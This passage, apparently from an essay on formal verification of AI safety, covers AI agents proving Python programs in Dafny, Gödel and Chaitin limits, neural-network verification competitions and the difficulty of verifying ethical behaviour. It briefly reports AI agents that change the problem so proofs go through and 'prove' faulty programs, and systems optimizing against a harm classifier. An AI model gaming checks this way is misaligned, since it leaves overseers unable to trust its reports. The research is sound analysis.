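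AI is making such proofs much easier to write, but it is not yet reliable at proving things about ordinary code. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, had AI agents translate 206 small Python programs, half of them with bugs, into Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The system gave a correct verdict on 57% of the programs, and 92% of the verdicts it gave were correct. It worked in stages, and safeguards stopped the agent from changing the problem to make the proof easier. An agent that used the checker without these stages "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones.

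Most of Lahiri's wrong verdicts came from wrong assumptions about a program's inputs. For example, a function that averages a list works only if the list isn't empty, and somebody has to specify for the prover whether it can be empty. So even a proof about a ten-line program relies on a small model of the world outside the program.

### What Gödel's theorem does and doesn't imply

People who argue that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe often cite Kurt Gödel. According to the modern form of his first incompleteness theorem of 1931, if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a program, then some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms.

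If some trustworthy set of axioms could prove the safety of every safe program, a search through its proofs would do what Pérez-Acle showed to be impossible. So for any trustworthy axioms, some safe programs have no safety proof. But the program one wants to use may not be among them, and stronger axioms may prove what weaker ones can't. Despite Gödel's theorem, mathematicians have proved many things about whole numbers, and engineers have verified seL4.

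In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) builds on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that is related to Gödel's. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Chaitin showed that for any trustworthy set of axioms there is a limit, and the axioms cannot prove that any particular record's complexity exceeds it. Hasan correctly deduces that for large n these axioms can never prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n". He then claims too much by concluding that no verifier can certify all complex records that comply.

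This doesn't follow, because the difficulty comes entirely from the second half of the statement. Suppose each record holds a car's speed and a photograph of the road, and the policy is a speed limit of 30. A checker that reads the speed can certify every compliant record, however complex the photograph is. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each record instead of relying on a fixed verifier. But the program that checks those proofs is itself a fixed verifier, so if the conclusion were right, many of the proofs he recommends could not exist.

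### What people have proved about neural networks

Proving how the networks inside AI systems will behave is difficult because there are so many cases to check. Turing's result is not the obstacle, because one pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps and so always ends.

Many networks consist of units that pass on a number if it is positive and otherwise output 0. A simple example has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two such units. The first receives x, the second receives x − 0.5, and the network outputs the first unit's result minus the second's. One might want to prove that this output never exceeds 0.6.

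- The quick method limits each unit separately. The first gives something between 0 and 1 and the second something between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at most 1. This is true but proves too little.
- The thorough method considers two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 0.5. If x is larger, the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. This proves the property.

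Each unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units can give up to 2³⁰⁰. Verification tools use quick limits wherever these are good enough and split into cases only where necessary.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, running each one on standard hardware and with standard formats to measure its speed and the size of problem it can handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A classic test case from earlier rounds is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units, about 13,000 adjustable parameters and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The tools check, for example, whether a network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The 2022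 competition also included a much larger network, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For that network, the tools had to check whether the label of a given photograph would stay the same after small changes to selected pixels.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal verification tools. The speaker adds that a proof may be irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. The proofs from network internals described earlier have so far worked only for tiny networks.

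Faster tools would not be enough to prove that a network behaves ethically. The properties in these competitions specify a numerical range of inputs and a numerical range of permitted outputs. One example is "If the other aircraft is within this distance and at this angle, this output is not the lowest." Nobody can specify in this way which replies to a frightened patient are kind, or which advice will turn out to be harmful.

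Whether advice does harm depends on what the person does with it, so a proof that it is harmless would need a world model that includes the person. Dalrymple and colleagues say that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, not what the outputs cause. The verified agents in the section on ethical norms avoided this difficulty because their programmers had already listed what each plan put at risk.

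For concepts that nobody can define by hand, one option Dalrymple and colleagues list is to use a second network to classify outputs as harmful or not, and to prove that the first network never produces an output the second classifies as harmful. The proof would be only as good as the second network's classifications. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can fail once a capable system optimizes against it. Somebody would also have to choose the norms that the second network learns.
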